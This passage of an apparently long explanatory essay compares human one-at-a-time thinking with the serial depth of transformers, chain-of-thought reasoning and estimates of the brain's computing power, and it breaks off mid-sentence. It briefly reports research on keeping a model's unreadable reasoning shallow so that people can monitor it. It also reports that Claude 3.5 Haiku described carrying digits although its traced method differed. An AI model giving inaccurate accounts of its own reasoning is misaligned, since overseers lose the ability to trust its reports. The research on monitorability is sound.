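Yue and colleagues looked for this queue with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the oxygen level of the blood. These changes lag seconds behind the activity of the neurons, but the lag in any one region is fairly constant, so researchers can still tell whether a region was active later in one condition than in another. The team took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as often as usual. When they delayed a sound by 300 milliseconds, the response of the auditory cortex peaked 350 milliseconds later, so the method could detect delays of that size.

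The 26 participants learned to respond to each of eight sounds by looking at a different position on a screen, and to each of eight colours by pressing a button with a different finger. With so many options, the choice took long enough to be tracked with the scanner. The sound and the colour came 300 or 1,500 milliseconds apart, in either order.

With the long gap, people took 1,072 milliseconds to respond to whichever stimulus came later, about the same as when they did that task alone. With the short gap, they took 1,607 milliseconds. The response to the earlier stimulus slowed by only 32 milliseconds. If we put the 535-millisecond delay in the later response into the formula above and average over both orders, the perception times cancel out, which leaves a choice stage of about 535 + 300 = 835 milliseconds. If the three-stage account is right, choosing took more than three quarters of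 the 1,072 milliseconds.

Yue and colleagues followed each task separately by training a computer program to identify, from the pattern of activity in a brain region, which of the eight sounds or colours a person was dealing with. They trained it on single-task trials, then applied it moment by moment to trials with both tasks.

In the auditory cortex, information about the sound appeared on time, even when the sound came shortly after the colour. In the *multiple-demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal regions active in many kinds of demanding task, information about the earlier stimulus appeared on time, but information about the later one peaked about 700 milliseconds late. In people with longer response delays, this later information also tended to start later, though the correlation was modest (0.44) and did not hold for the time of the peak.

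The multiple-demand network may not be the whole bottleneck. On trials with slow responses, activity in the hand area of the motor cortex lasted longer instead of starting later. Yue and colleagues infer that this area helps choose the movement as well as carry it out.

This is good evidence for a queue, but it has gaps. The evidence that perception runs in parallel comes mainly from sounds, because the eye movements in the sound task also activated the visual cortex and made the results there hard to interpret. A delay in the averages also doesn't rule out a brief overlap between two choices.

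### A switch that connects one input to one response

Recognising a face relies on connections that the brain already has. But a person told to respond to a high tone with the right index finger can do so almost immediately, although nobody is born with a connection between the two. Zylberberg and colleagues think that a flexible switch, which they call the router, makes this possible. They simulated one in a network of 21,000 spiking neurons and about 47 million synapses.

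The network has two sensory pathways, which we can think of as hearing and sight, each with three layers. A stimulus sends a wave of activity up its own pathway even when the other is busy, so the two pathways can process stimuli in parallel.

In the top sensory layer, neurons that respond to the same stimulus excite each other. They keep firing for a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus has gone, so this layer acts as a memory buffer.

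The next stage is the router, where each group of neurons links one stimulus to one response. The group adds up signals from the buffer over time, and when its activity crosses a threshold, it triggers a burst in the motor neurons. Signals from the senses aren't enough to reach the threshold, so the group also needs input from task-setting neurons, which represent the instruction the person is following.

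The task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit each other, so only one task can use the router at a time. Once the network responds, the motor neurons shut down the finished task's activity, which lets the other task's neurons take over.

If a light comes on while the network is processing a tone, the light's signal travels up the visual pathway and waits in the buffer. The router neurons for the light receive the signal, but without input from their task-setting neurons they stay below threshold until the network has responded to the tone. In simulations, each extra millisecond between the tone and the light shortened the delay in responding to the light by one millisecond, and the response to the tone was unaffected. The network also reproduced the results for comparing numbers.

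Information can also be lost while it waits. Zylberberg and colleagues followed the later stimulus with a *mask*, a burst of irrelevant input that makes the buffer fade faster. When the stimuli were 50 milliseconds apart, the network responded correctly to the later one in only 49% of trials and usually gave no response in the rest. When they were 500 milliseconds apart, it was correct in 90%. People have the same difficulty, called the *attentional blink*, when they look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures or letters. In the network, a stronger first stimulus freed the router sooner and raised accuracy on the later one from 49% to 76%.

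However, Zylberberg and colleagues built the inhibition between tasks into the simulation, so its one-at-a-time behaviour isn't a discovery. They showed that this inhibition is enough to reproduce detailed measurements of people's response times. They simulated only two tasks with two possible stimuli each, and did not test how the design would perform with thousands of possible instructions.

### Passing a result to the next step

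In mental arithmetic, one operation often uses the result of the one before, as when a person recalls that 6 × 4 = 24 and then adds the carried 4. If the router model is right, the brain has to connect the digits 6 and 4 to its store of multiplication facts, put the answer in a buffer, and then connect that buffer to its store of addition facts. Zylberberg and colleagues describe such chains as a natural extension of their model but haven't simulated them.

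Each step in a chain takes an estimated 100 to 500 milliseconds, or 10 to 50 times as long as a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. In the model, much of this time passes while activity in the router builds up to the threshold. Releasing one task and setting up another also takes time, partly because the task-setting neurons act on the router through slow synapses, whose effect takes about 100 milliseconds to fade.

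ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought, has a shorter basic step, applying one if-then rule about every 50 milliseconds. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that one pass through the router corresponds to several of these steps, so a 300-millisecond pass would contain about six.

At 100 to 500 milliseconds a step, the 15 operations in 347 × 86 would take 1.5 to 7.5 seconds if each took one step. Most people take about half a minute, which is enough time for 60 to 300 steps. Each operation therefore probably needs several passes through the router. A person has to find the right digits, recall the arithmetic fact, store the answer and keep refreshing everything else in memory.

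Fast calculators seem to need far fewer passes. The record-holder Aaryan Shukla took about 200 to 250 milliseconds per single-digit product, including the additions, which is within the range for a single step. If each product goes through a router, he can take very few other steps between products.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures the slowness of deliberate behaviour in another way, by how much information a person's actions carry. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million.

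Their main example is an expert typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 5 characters per word, this makes 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, which gives

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Deliberate thought seems to be slow even when it doesn't depend on how fast the fingers move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in about 65 bits. In a record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits a second. Someone who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

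The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second, for choosing between lights or memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They think some of the higher figures, such as 39 for speech, don't fully account for the redundancy in language. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits a second for deliberate control.

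The senses take in far more information. A single colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye's 6 million such cells can together transmit about 1.6 billion. That is more than 100 million times the typist's rate. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* takes its title from Meister's description of this ratio.

The two numbers measure different things, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. The figure for the eye includes every detail that its cells could transmit, whereas the figure for behaviour includes only the distinctions that matter to a task. Recognising one friend out of a thousand yields 10 bits, however much of the image the brain has to process to do it. Doing one thing at a time also explains only part of the ratio. In Scientific American, Meister says that a thousand parallel thoughts of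 10 bits a second each would narrow the gap. They would total 10,000 bits a second, and the eye's rate would still be about 100,000 times higher.

A limit of 10 bits a second also doesn't explain why mental multiplication is slow. There are 81,000 ways to pair a three-digit number with a two-digit number, so the answer to 347 × 86 carries at most about 16 bits. A person who takes half a minute to produce it is working at about half a bit a second, well below the limit. The intermediate steps take up the time, and hardly any of them appear in the answer.

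### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He expected that including these would give a "vastly higher" rate, but he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, quantifies this objection. If 14 groups of joints can each be in 10 positions, and we record them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. This calculation treats every position as equally likely and unrelated to the others, which is like counting each of the typist's keystrokes as 4.7 bits. Walking is repetitive and the joints move together, so the true figure must be lower, though it could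 still be well above 10 bits a second.

Sauerbrei's objection narrows the claim but doesn't undermine the case for a central bottleneck. People can walk and hold a conversation at once, so the control of walking must largely bypass whatever makes them take other decisions one at a time.

The rate may not be constant either. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argued that the brain needs almost no processing to follow the predictable part of a target's motion, so only the unpredictable part should count toward the information rate. Measured this way, people's rate rose as the tracking task became harder. Lam and Zénon take this as support for the idea that people weigh the benefits of mental effort against its drawbacks. On that view, a low rate on an easy task may reflect how much effort people chose to make rather than the limit of their ability.

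*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) accepts 10 bits a second as a typical order of magnitude but points out that every estimate comes from people using their natural bodies on a fixed task. The speedcubing example makes it unlikely that the body is the main limit, but it doesn't show what a brain could do with a different kind of output.

### Why not several decisions at once?

Zheng and Meister argue that the brain has enough neurons to make many decisions at once, so competition for neurons does not explain the bottleneck. One realistic simulation of a simple perceptual decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly manages flight, courtship and fighting with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

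They also doubt that the brain needs huge numbers of neurons to average out noise. A single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the monkey itself can. A cortical neuron firing a few times a second can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the typist.

By the same reasoning, a billion prefrontal neurons would be enough for nearly 50,000 copies of Zylberberg and colleagues' network. But that network performs only two fixed tasks, so it is a poor guide to how many neurons a router needs to connect almost anything to anything. Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch rapidly between many small tasks. A driver, for instance, looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer and uses each view differently.

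A better explanation is that parallel decisions would interfere with each other. If the word "red" is printed in blue ink, the correct answer is "red" when the task is to read the word and "blue" when the task is to name the ink. If both instructions had access to the router, the person might give either answer. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that responding to a tone and a light doesn't create this conflict when each has its own response. They suggest that the brain uses the same control for all tasks because some of them do conflict.

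Interference would be much harder to avoid if different tasks used the same router neurons. Giving every link its own group of neurons would soon become impractical, since a thousand stimuli and a thousand responses make a million links. Representing links as patterns of activity across shared neurons takes far fewer neurons. Forty neurons, with any twenty active at a time, have more than 100 billion possible patterns. But two patterns get mixed up if they are active in the same neurons at once. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 together represent one link, and 3 and 4 another. If all four are active, the rest of the brain can't distinguish these two links from a pair represented by 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

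Multiplication facts would have the same problem. If a person tried to recall 6 × 4 and 8 × 7 at the same time, the digits 4, 6, 7 and 8 would all be active, and nothing would distinguish these questions from 6 × 7 and 8 × 4. To keep the questions apart, the brain would need a second copy of the multiplication table, because one part of the brain can't use the synaptic weights in another. The brain presumably has room for six copies, but it would have to learn each one.

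This explanation also fits the fMRI results. The two tasks used different senses and different parts of the body, but information about both appeared in the multiple-demand network. Yue and colleagues suggest that the network's flexibility limits its ability to handle several tasks at once. However, their images can't show whether the two tasks used the same neurons, so the key assumption remains untested.

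Zheng and Meister favour an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one decision at a time about where to go. Human thought may have inherited this limit. Memory champions often remember a list by imagining a walk past its items, which hints at a connection between thought and navigation.

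This would explain why the brain never had to evolve a way around interference, even though one would be useful today. A chess player who could examine many lines of play at once would have a great advantage, but even grandmasters examine them one at a time. As Zheng and Meister acknowledge, the evolutionary explanation doesn't cover how the brain enforces the limit. The router model does, so the two are compatible. The evolutionary explanation is the hardest of the three to test.

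### Habit, hard limit and practice

People seem unable to stop queuing tasks simply by choosing to. Yue and colleagues cite experiments in which people still queued when working in parallel would have been more efficient and earned them more money. Habit may still contribute, since experimenters usually tell people to respond in a fixed order, which encourages them to finish one task before starting the other. When the order is free, people sometimes respond to the later stimulus first.

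The fMRI experiment used new and arbitrary tasks, and Yue and colleagues excluded three people who did no better than chance on at least one of the pairings they were meant to learn. Practised skills may depend less on the router, because the brain could build a direct connection for a link that someone uses thousands of times, as it does for recognising words.

Typing suggests that practice combines familiar sequences of letters into single choices, each covering several keystrokes. An expert hits a key every 100 milliseconds, which would be barely enough time for one router step per key. When the letters are random, the expert types much more slowly.

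Practice doesn't seem to raise the overall rate by much. After intensive training, memory champions and professional video game players still manage only about 5 to 18 bits a second. Even Shukla seems to work out his products one at a time. These experts were doing a single task, so their results are only indirect evidence about doing two tasks at once.

Practice can hide the bottleneck in a two-task test without removing it. In the example of the tone and the light, the delay with a 50-millisecond gap was 150 milliseconds. If practice shortened the choice of a key from 200 milliseconds to 50, the formula would give a delay of 100 + 50 − 50 − 100 = 0. The person would appear to do both tasks at once, although the choices still happened one after the other. Presenting the tone and the light at exactly the same time would reveal the bottleneck, because the delay would then be 50 milliseconds.

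## Do artificial neural networks show the same contrast?

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, show a similar contrast. In one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output, a model does an enormous amount of computation in a fixed number of steps. To take more steps, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back in. But these models have trouble with different arithmetic problems than people do. Without writing out intermediate results, some can multiply two four-digit numbers but usually fail at half a dozen small operations in a row.

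### A fixed number of wide layers

A language model uses the text so far to predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all current models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates all the lists.

Each layer has two parts. In the first, *attention*, every position collects information from earlier positions. The network compares the position's list with the earlier ones, gives the best matches the largest weights, and uses those weights to add up information from the lists. In the second part, each list goes through two rounds of weighted sums with learned weights, much like two layers of idealised neurons. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one.

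When a model processes a question, each layer handles all the question's tokens at the same time. A longer question therefore takes more computation but goes through the same number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026 whose weights anyone can download, has 61 layers, and a question goes through all 61 whether it is "2 + 2" or a research problem.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out the depth of a much smaller model, Google's Gemma3-1B. They count gates that each combine two 32-bit numbers into one, so a long sum takes roughly one level of gates for each round of pairing. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 look back over only 512 tokens and need 73 levels each. The other four can look back over 32,768 tokens and need 79 each. Choosing the next token takes another 32 levels, which gives

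22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

For a standard transformer, they give the approximate formula

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each list, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Gemma3-1B has lists of 1,152 numbers, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the length of the lists would add only four levels per layer, but doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

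A neuron adds thousands of inputs in one step, so a fairer comparison with the brain counts each weighted sum as one step. Gemma3-1B has six weighted sums in a row in each layer, four in attention and two afterwards, or 156 in all. A model with 61 layers would have 366 at the same rate, which would take a chain of neurons nearly four seconds. A forward pass therefore has far more steps in a row than the ten to fifteen people need to spot an animal, but far fewer than the thousands in half a minute of mental arithmetic.

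The depth of a pass has grown slowly. Among the open-weight models that Sheffield and colleagues compared, depth rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights is only about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if current trends continue. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra (2026), are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

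The count can also be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 levels come from a repeated rescaling step that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure because the step can't do any real reasoning.

### What fits into one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer's forward pass can only solve problems in TC0, the class that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. They assume that the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text, and that the transformer stores each number in at most about c × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. The second assumption is realistic for models that use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, because log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens.

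The proof replaces the transformer with a threshold circuit, one layer at a time. A number with c log₂ n bits has only

2^(c log₂ n) = nᶜ

possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can replace an operation on it. Attention also has to add up contributions from as many as n positions, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of layers. If that adding takes a circuit of depth a, a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

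3 + (9 + 2a)L

The length of the text doesn't appear in this formula. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a uniform version, in which one simple program can generate the circuits for every length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that if a problem is proven to lie outside this version of TC0, such transformers can't solve it in one pass. If P is larger than NC, as most researchers believe, they can't solve the problems of evaluating circuits and predicting Rule 110 in one pass.

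*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) found a tighter limit for transformers whose precision stays fixed as the text grows. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems that a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With a reasonable number of gates, these circuits can't compute parity or multiply numbers once the inputs are long enough.

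All these results are about inputs that grow without limit. They don't show that 61 layers are too few for any particular sum, and most sums people care about are short. They also don't show that training will find the right weights whenever a solution exists.

### Writing as extra depth

After each pass, the model adds the chosen token to the text, and the next pass takes it as input. A model that writes out its intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) can therefore send a result from its last layer back to its first.

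For example, a model doing the repeated squaring in a time-lock puzzle can write down each remainder and read it back in for the next squaring. If Gemma3-1B writes 1,000 tokens, the whole computation can be nearly two million levels deep.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. We can picture the model evaluating one gate per step. Attention finds the values of the gate's inputs in the text so far, then the model computes the gate's output and writes it as a 0 or a 1. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on circuit evaluation and repeated squaring, especially for networks with few layers.

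In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that writing out intermediate steps adds little to the range of problems a transformer can solve if the number of steps is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the input, but adds more if it is proportional to n. For an input of a million tokens, that is the difference between about 20 steps and a million.

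A written token also carries little information, at most 18 bits in Gemma3-1B, which selects each token from a list of 262,144. Later passes can use the intermediate results from earlier tokens, but each layer can only use results from the layers below it. A result from the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only through a written token.

Some experimental designs avoid this channel. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Meta's COCONUT feeds the last layer's list of numbers straight back into the first layer. With 1,000 such steps, it would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass without producing any readable text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced the measure that Sheffield and colleagues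 refined. Both groups want developers to keep the unreadable part of a computation shallow so that people can monitor it.

Developers already offer the same network with different amounts of written reasoning. DeepSeek's report on its model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three such settings, named Non-Think, High and Max.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues use these theorems to make a broader claim, the *Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, adding parallel computation is not enough, and that further progress requires more serial computation. They classify the main designs as follows:

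| Design | Can its steps run in parallel? | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of artificial neurons without loops | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model (such as Mamba), one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself | No | Yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
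| Diffusion model built on a network in TC0 | Not with known methods | No |

The last row is surprising because a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, looks serial, as it cleans up random noise over many steps. But its output approaches the final result quickly. The remaining error is proportional to k/T, where T is the number of steps and k measures how many independent ways the output can vary. If k is fixed, a fixed number of steps gets close enough however long the input is. Liu and colleagues proved that such a model can only solve problems in TC0, even with unlimited steps.

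This fits experimental results. In one study, image generation stopped improving at about 300 steps. In another, a text diffusion model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem doesn't apply if k grows with the size of the problem, or if the trained network is inaccurate.

Liu and colleagues also collect evidence that depth can help where width doesn't. On a task with a simulated humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had over a hundred times as many weights between its layers. On four sets of mathematics problems, language models did better by writing one long chain of thought than by writing several short ones and taking a majority vote, even with the same total number of tokens.

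Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis, like the theory behind it, rests on an unproved assumption and concerns exact answers in the worst case. They add that for problems outside P, the total amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

Their case seems strongest for simulating physical systems and weakest for school mathematics. They compare a word problem to an arithmetic circuit, in which each operation uses earlier results. But a typical word problem needs only a few operations, so one pass should be deep enough. If the problem uses each intermediate result only once, Brent's method can also shorten the chain. The comparison with majority voting is weak evidence too, because a long chain of thought also gives a model a chance to correct its mistakes.

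### Sums without written steps

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1, which didn't match what they had found.

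Multiplication is harder for transformers to learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) studied small networks trained on products of two four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed. Training succeeded when it began with written steps and gradually removed them, or when it included an extra training signal for the running sum in each column. The middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of digits and on carries from the columns to their right, and ordinary training produced weights that didn't capture these dependencies. The successful networks had only a few layers, so lack of depth didn't cause the failure.

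Much larger models can calculate these products. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplication and nested arithmetic, with 1,000 problems of each kind. The models saw ten examples with answers but no working, and then had to answer immediately. On products of two four-digit numbers, accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. On calculations with five to seven nested operations, it ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-235B to 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

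Twelve of the 13 models did better on the products than on the nested calculations. Qwen3.5-397B, the best at multiplying, got only 18.9% of the nested calculations right. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with 98.5% on the products, but its scores are less certain. The researchers couldn't fill in the beginning of its answer through its interface, as they did for most of the other models, and this may have biased the results.

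Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes more work than doing seven small nested operations, since it involves 16 products of single digits and many additions. But those 16 products don't depend on each other, whereas each nested operation may need the result of the one inside it. The results therefore fit the idea that a model that doesn't write out its steps does better on wide problems than on deep ones.

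The fit is only rough, because the two tasks differ in other ways and seven operations are far fewer than the dozens of layers in these models. An answer with seven or eight digits also usually takes several tokens, so a model can use the digits it has already written to work out the rest. Still, trained networks can multiply in far fewer steps than people take, as three-layer circuits can in theory.

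### Long chains and their errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many simple steps a model can carry out before it makes a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then had to look up the numbers for a list of words and add them to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the facts the model needed.

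To see how many steps a model could do in one reply, they looked for the longest list of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason in writing, managed over 100. Other models that reasoned in writing got further still:

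| Model, with written reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

These are models from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them on many other tasks.

Written reasoning clearly helps, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up a list can in theory be done in parallel. Adding 2,176 numbers in pairs takes only 12 rounds, which should fit into one pass. The limit of six words therefore reflects what these models had learned to do in one pass, and a model trained specifically for the task might do much better.

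In another experiment, the models received one word at a time and had to reply with the new total immediately. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, as in the formula for mental multiplication, a model has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 / ln p

steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy can make the longest reliable run ten times as long.

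The errors were not independent, however. Nearly all the models got almost every first step right, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake, so its average accuracy per step must have been below about 95.5%.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more mistakes a model made at step 100. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong totals may make another wrong total more likely. Larger models were just as vulnerable to self-conditioning. Smaller models also became less accurate when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests that the length of the text matters too.

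Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because there are no earlier errors to copy. It matters more for tasks where a model could recover from a mistake. In this experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing showed no self-conditioning, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training by reward may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, and the input for each new step left out these models' earlier reasoning. Deleting the earlier answers also helped models that didn't reason in writing.

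Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers have mostly added depth by having models write out longer reasoning, rather than by making each pass much deeper. Many systems can also use tools, such as programs they write and run themselves. The theorems about a single pass don't limit a system that can write as many steps as it needs.

### Where the likeness to the brain ends

A person multiplying 347 by 86 in their head has to remember up to ten digits while calculating, and often forgets some. A model's written digits don't change, and attention can copy any of them in a single pass. In this respect a chain of thought is more like working on paper than in the head. But a model can still make mistakes with an intact record, as the smaller models did after a hundred correct answers.

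A transformer also uses the same weights at every position in the text, so it can recall six products at once by applying one stored multiplication table at six positions in the same layer. The brain would probably need six copies of the table to do this. Reusing weights may help explain why some models multiply so well without written steps, although Baherwani and colleagues' scores don't show whether it does.

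In an ordinary forward pass, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so a transformer has to finish the pass and choose a token before a late result can reach an early layer. The brain's visual system seems to use feedback within a few hundred milliseconds to recognise difficult images. Looped transformers are closer to the brain in this respect, since they pass signals through the same layers again before choosing a token.

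People and transformers also go one step at a time for different reasons. People probably do so because decisions that share the same neurons interfere with each other, whereas each pass of a transformer needs the token from the previous one. Separate copies of a transformer can write separate chains of thought at the same time without interfering, but they help little with a single long calculation. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

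## How much computing does the brain do, if it is so bad at sums?

A person multiplying 347 by 86 in their head does about 15 operations in half a minute, or one every two seconds. But many estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain are close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is two million billion times as fast and roughly what one H100 chip can do. Both figures can be right. The brain does arithmetic by a slow procedure, using parts suited to other work, so its speed at arithmetic doesn't show how much those parts compute.

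The figure of 10¹⁵ is still very uncertain. Estimates run from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹, and the main dispute is over how much useful computation happens when one spike arrives at one synapse.

### A laptop that simulates a calculator

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) describes two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, which takes a few ticks of its clock. Or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, the chip of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. The simulation has to track thousands of transistors and wires, so it takes far longer to reach the same answer.

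Judging the brain by its long multiplication would badly underestimate its computing power, much as judging the laptop by its simulated calculator would. To multiply with pen and paper, the brain uses networks that recognise, remember and switch between tasks, which fits von Neumann's idea of mathematics as a secondary language. Meanwhile, the rest of the brain keeps interpreting what the person sees and holding the body upright, and none of that work appears in the answer.

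Language models have the same mismatch, and in their case we can count the operations. A model does about two FLOPs for each weight it uses, so one that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 200 billion FLOPs before it writes a single digit, and that digit can still be wrong. GLM-4.7, one of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested, failed on more than two thirds of the products of two four-digit numbers.

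The comparison with the laptop isn't perfect, because the laptop could multiply directly and the brain apparently can't. Most of the brain's synapses hold weights that are useful for something else, so they aren't available for long multiplication.

### Counting synaptic events

For his 2020 report, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. He was looking for an amount that would be enough, not the smallest possible amount. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary, compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

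The method he trusts most asks what it would cost to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. It starts with *synaptic events*, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per synaptic event = FLOP/s

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
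| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low figure of one FLOP follows from the weighted sum. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the model doesn't need to multiply and only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs to follow the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith's high figure of 100 leaves room for other complications.

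A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to do this calculation at every time step, even if no spike has arrived. Carlsmith compares three models of a neuron:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off, applied every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
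| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the channels that produce a spike | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

This happens to give the same range as for the synapses. He thinks learning probably fits within it too, although nobody knows the brain's learning rule. In artificial networks, the usual learning method only about doubles the computing needed to run the network. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. For example, a neuron that releases the hormone oxytocin sends out only about one packet every few seconds.

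The total depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Most of those updates would change nothing, so a well-designed program could probably skip them.

Other people's estimates aren't much of a check on this one, because many use the same method and would all be wrong if the method were. Carlsmith lists nine from 1989 to 2017 that multiply synapses by firing rates, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The results differ mainly because of the synapse counts and firing rates chosen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, reached 10¹⁷ in 1998 by assuming 100 signals a second at each synapse.

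### Scaling up from the eye

Another method is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million *ganglion cells* send its output to the rest of the brain, each reporting on a small patch of the visual field. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one patch took about 100 calculations. If the retina does this ten times a second, it performs

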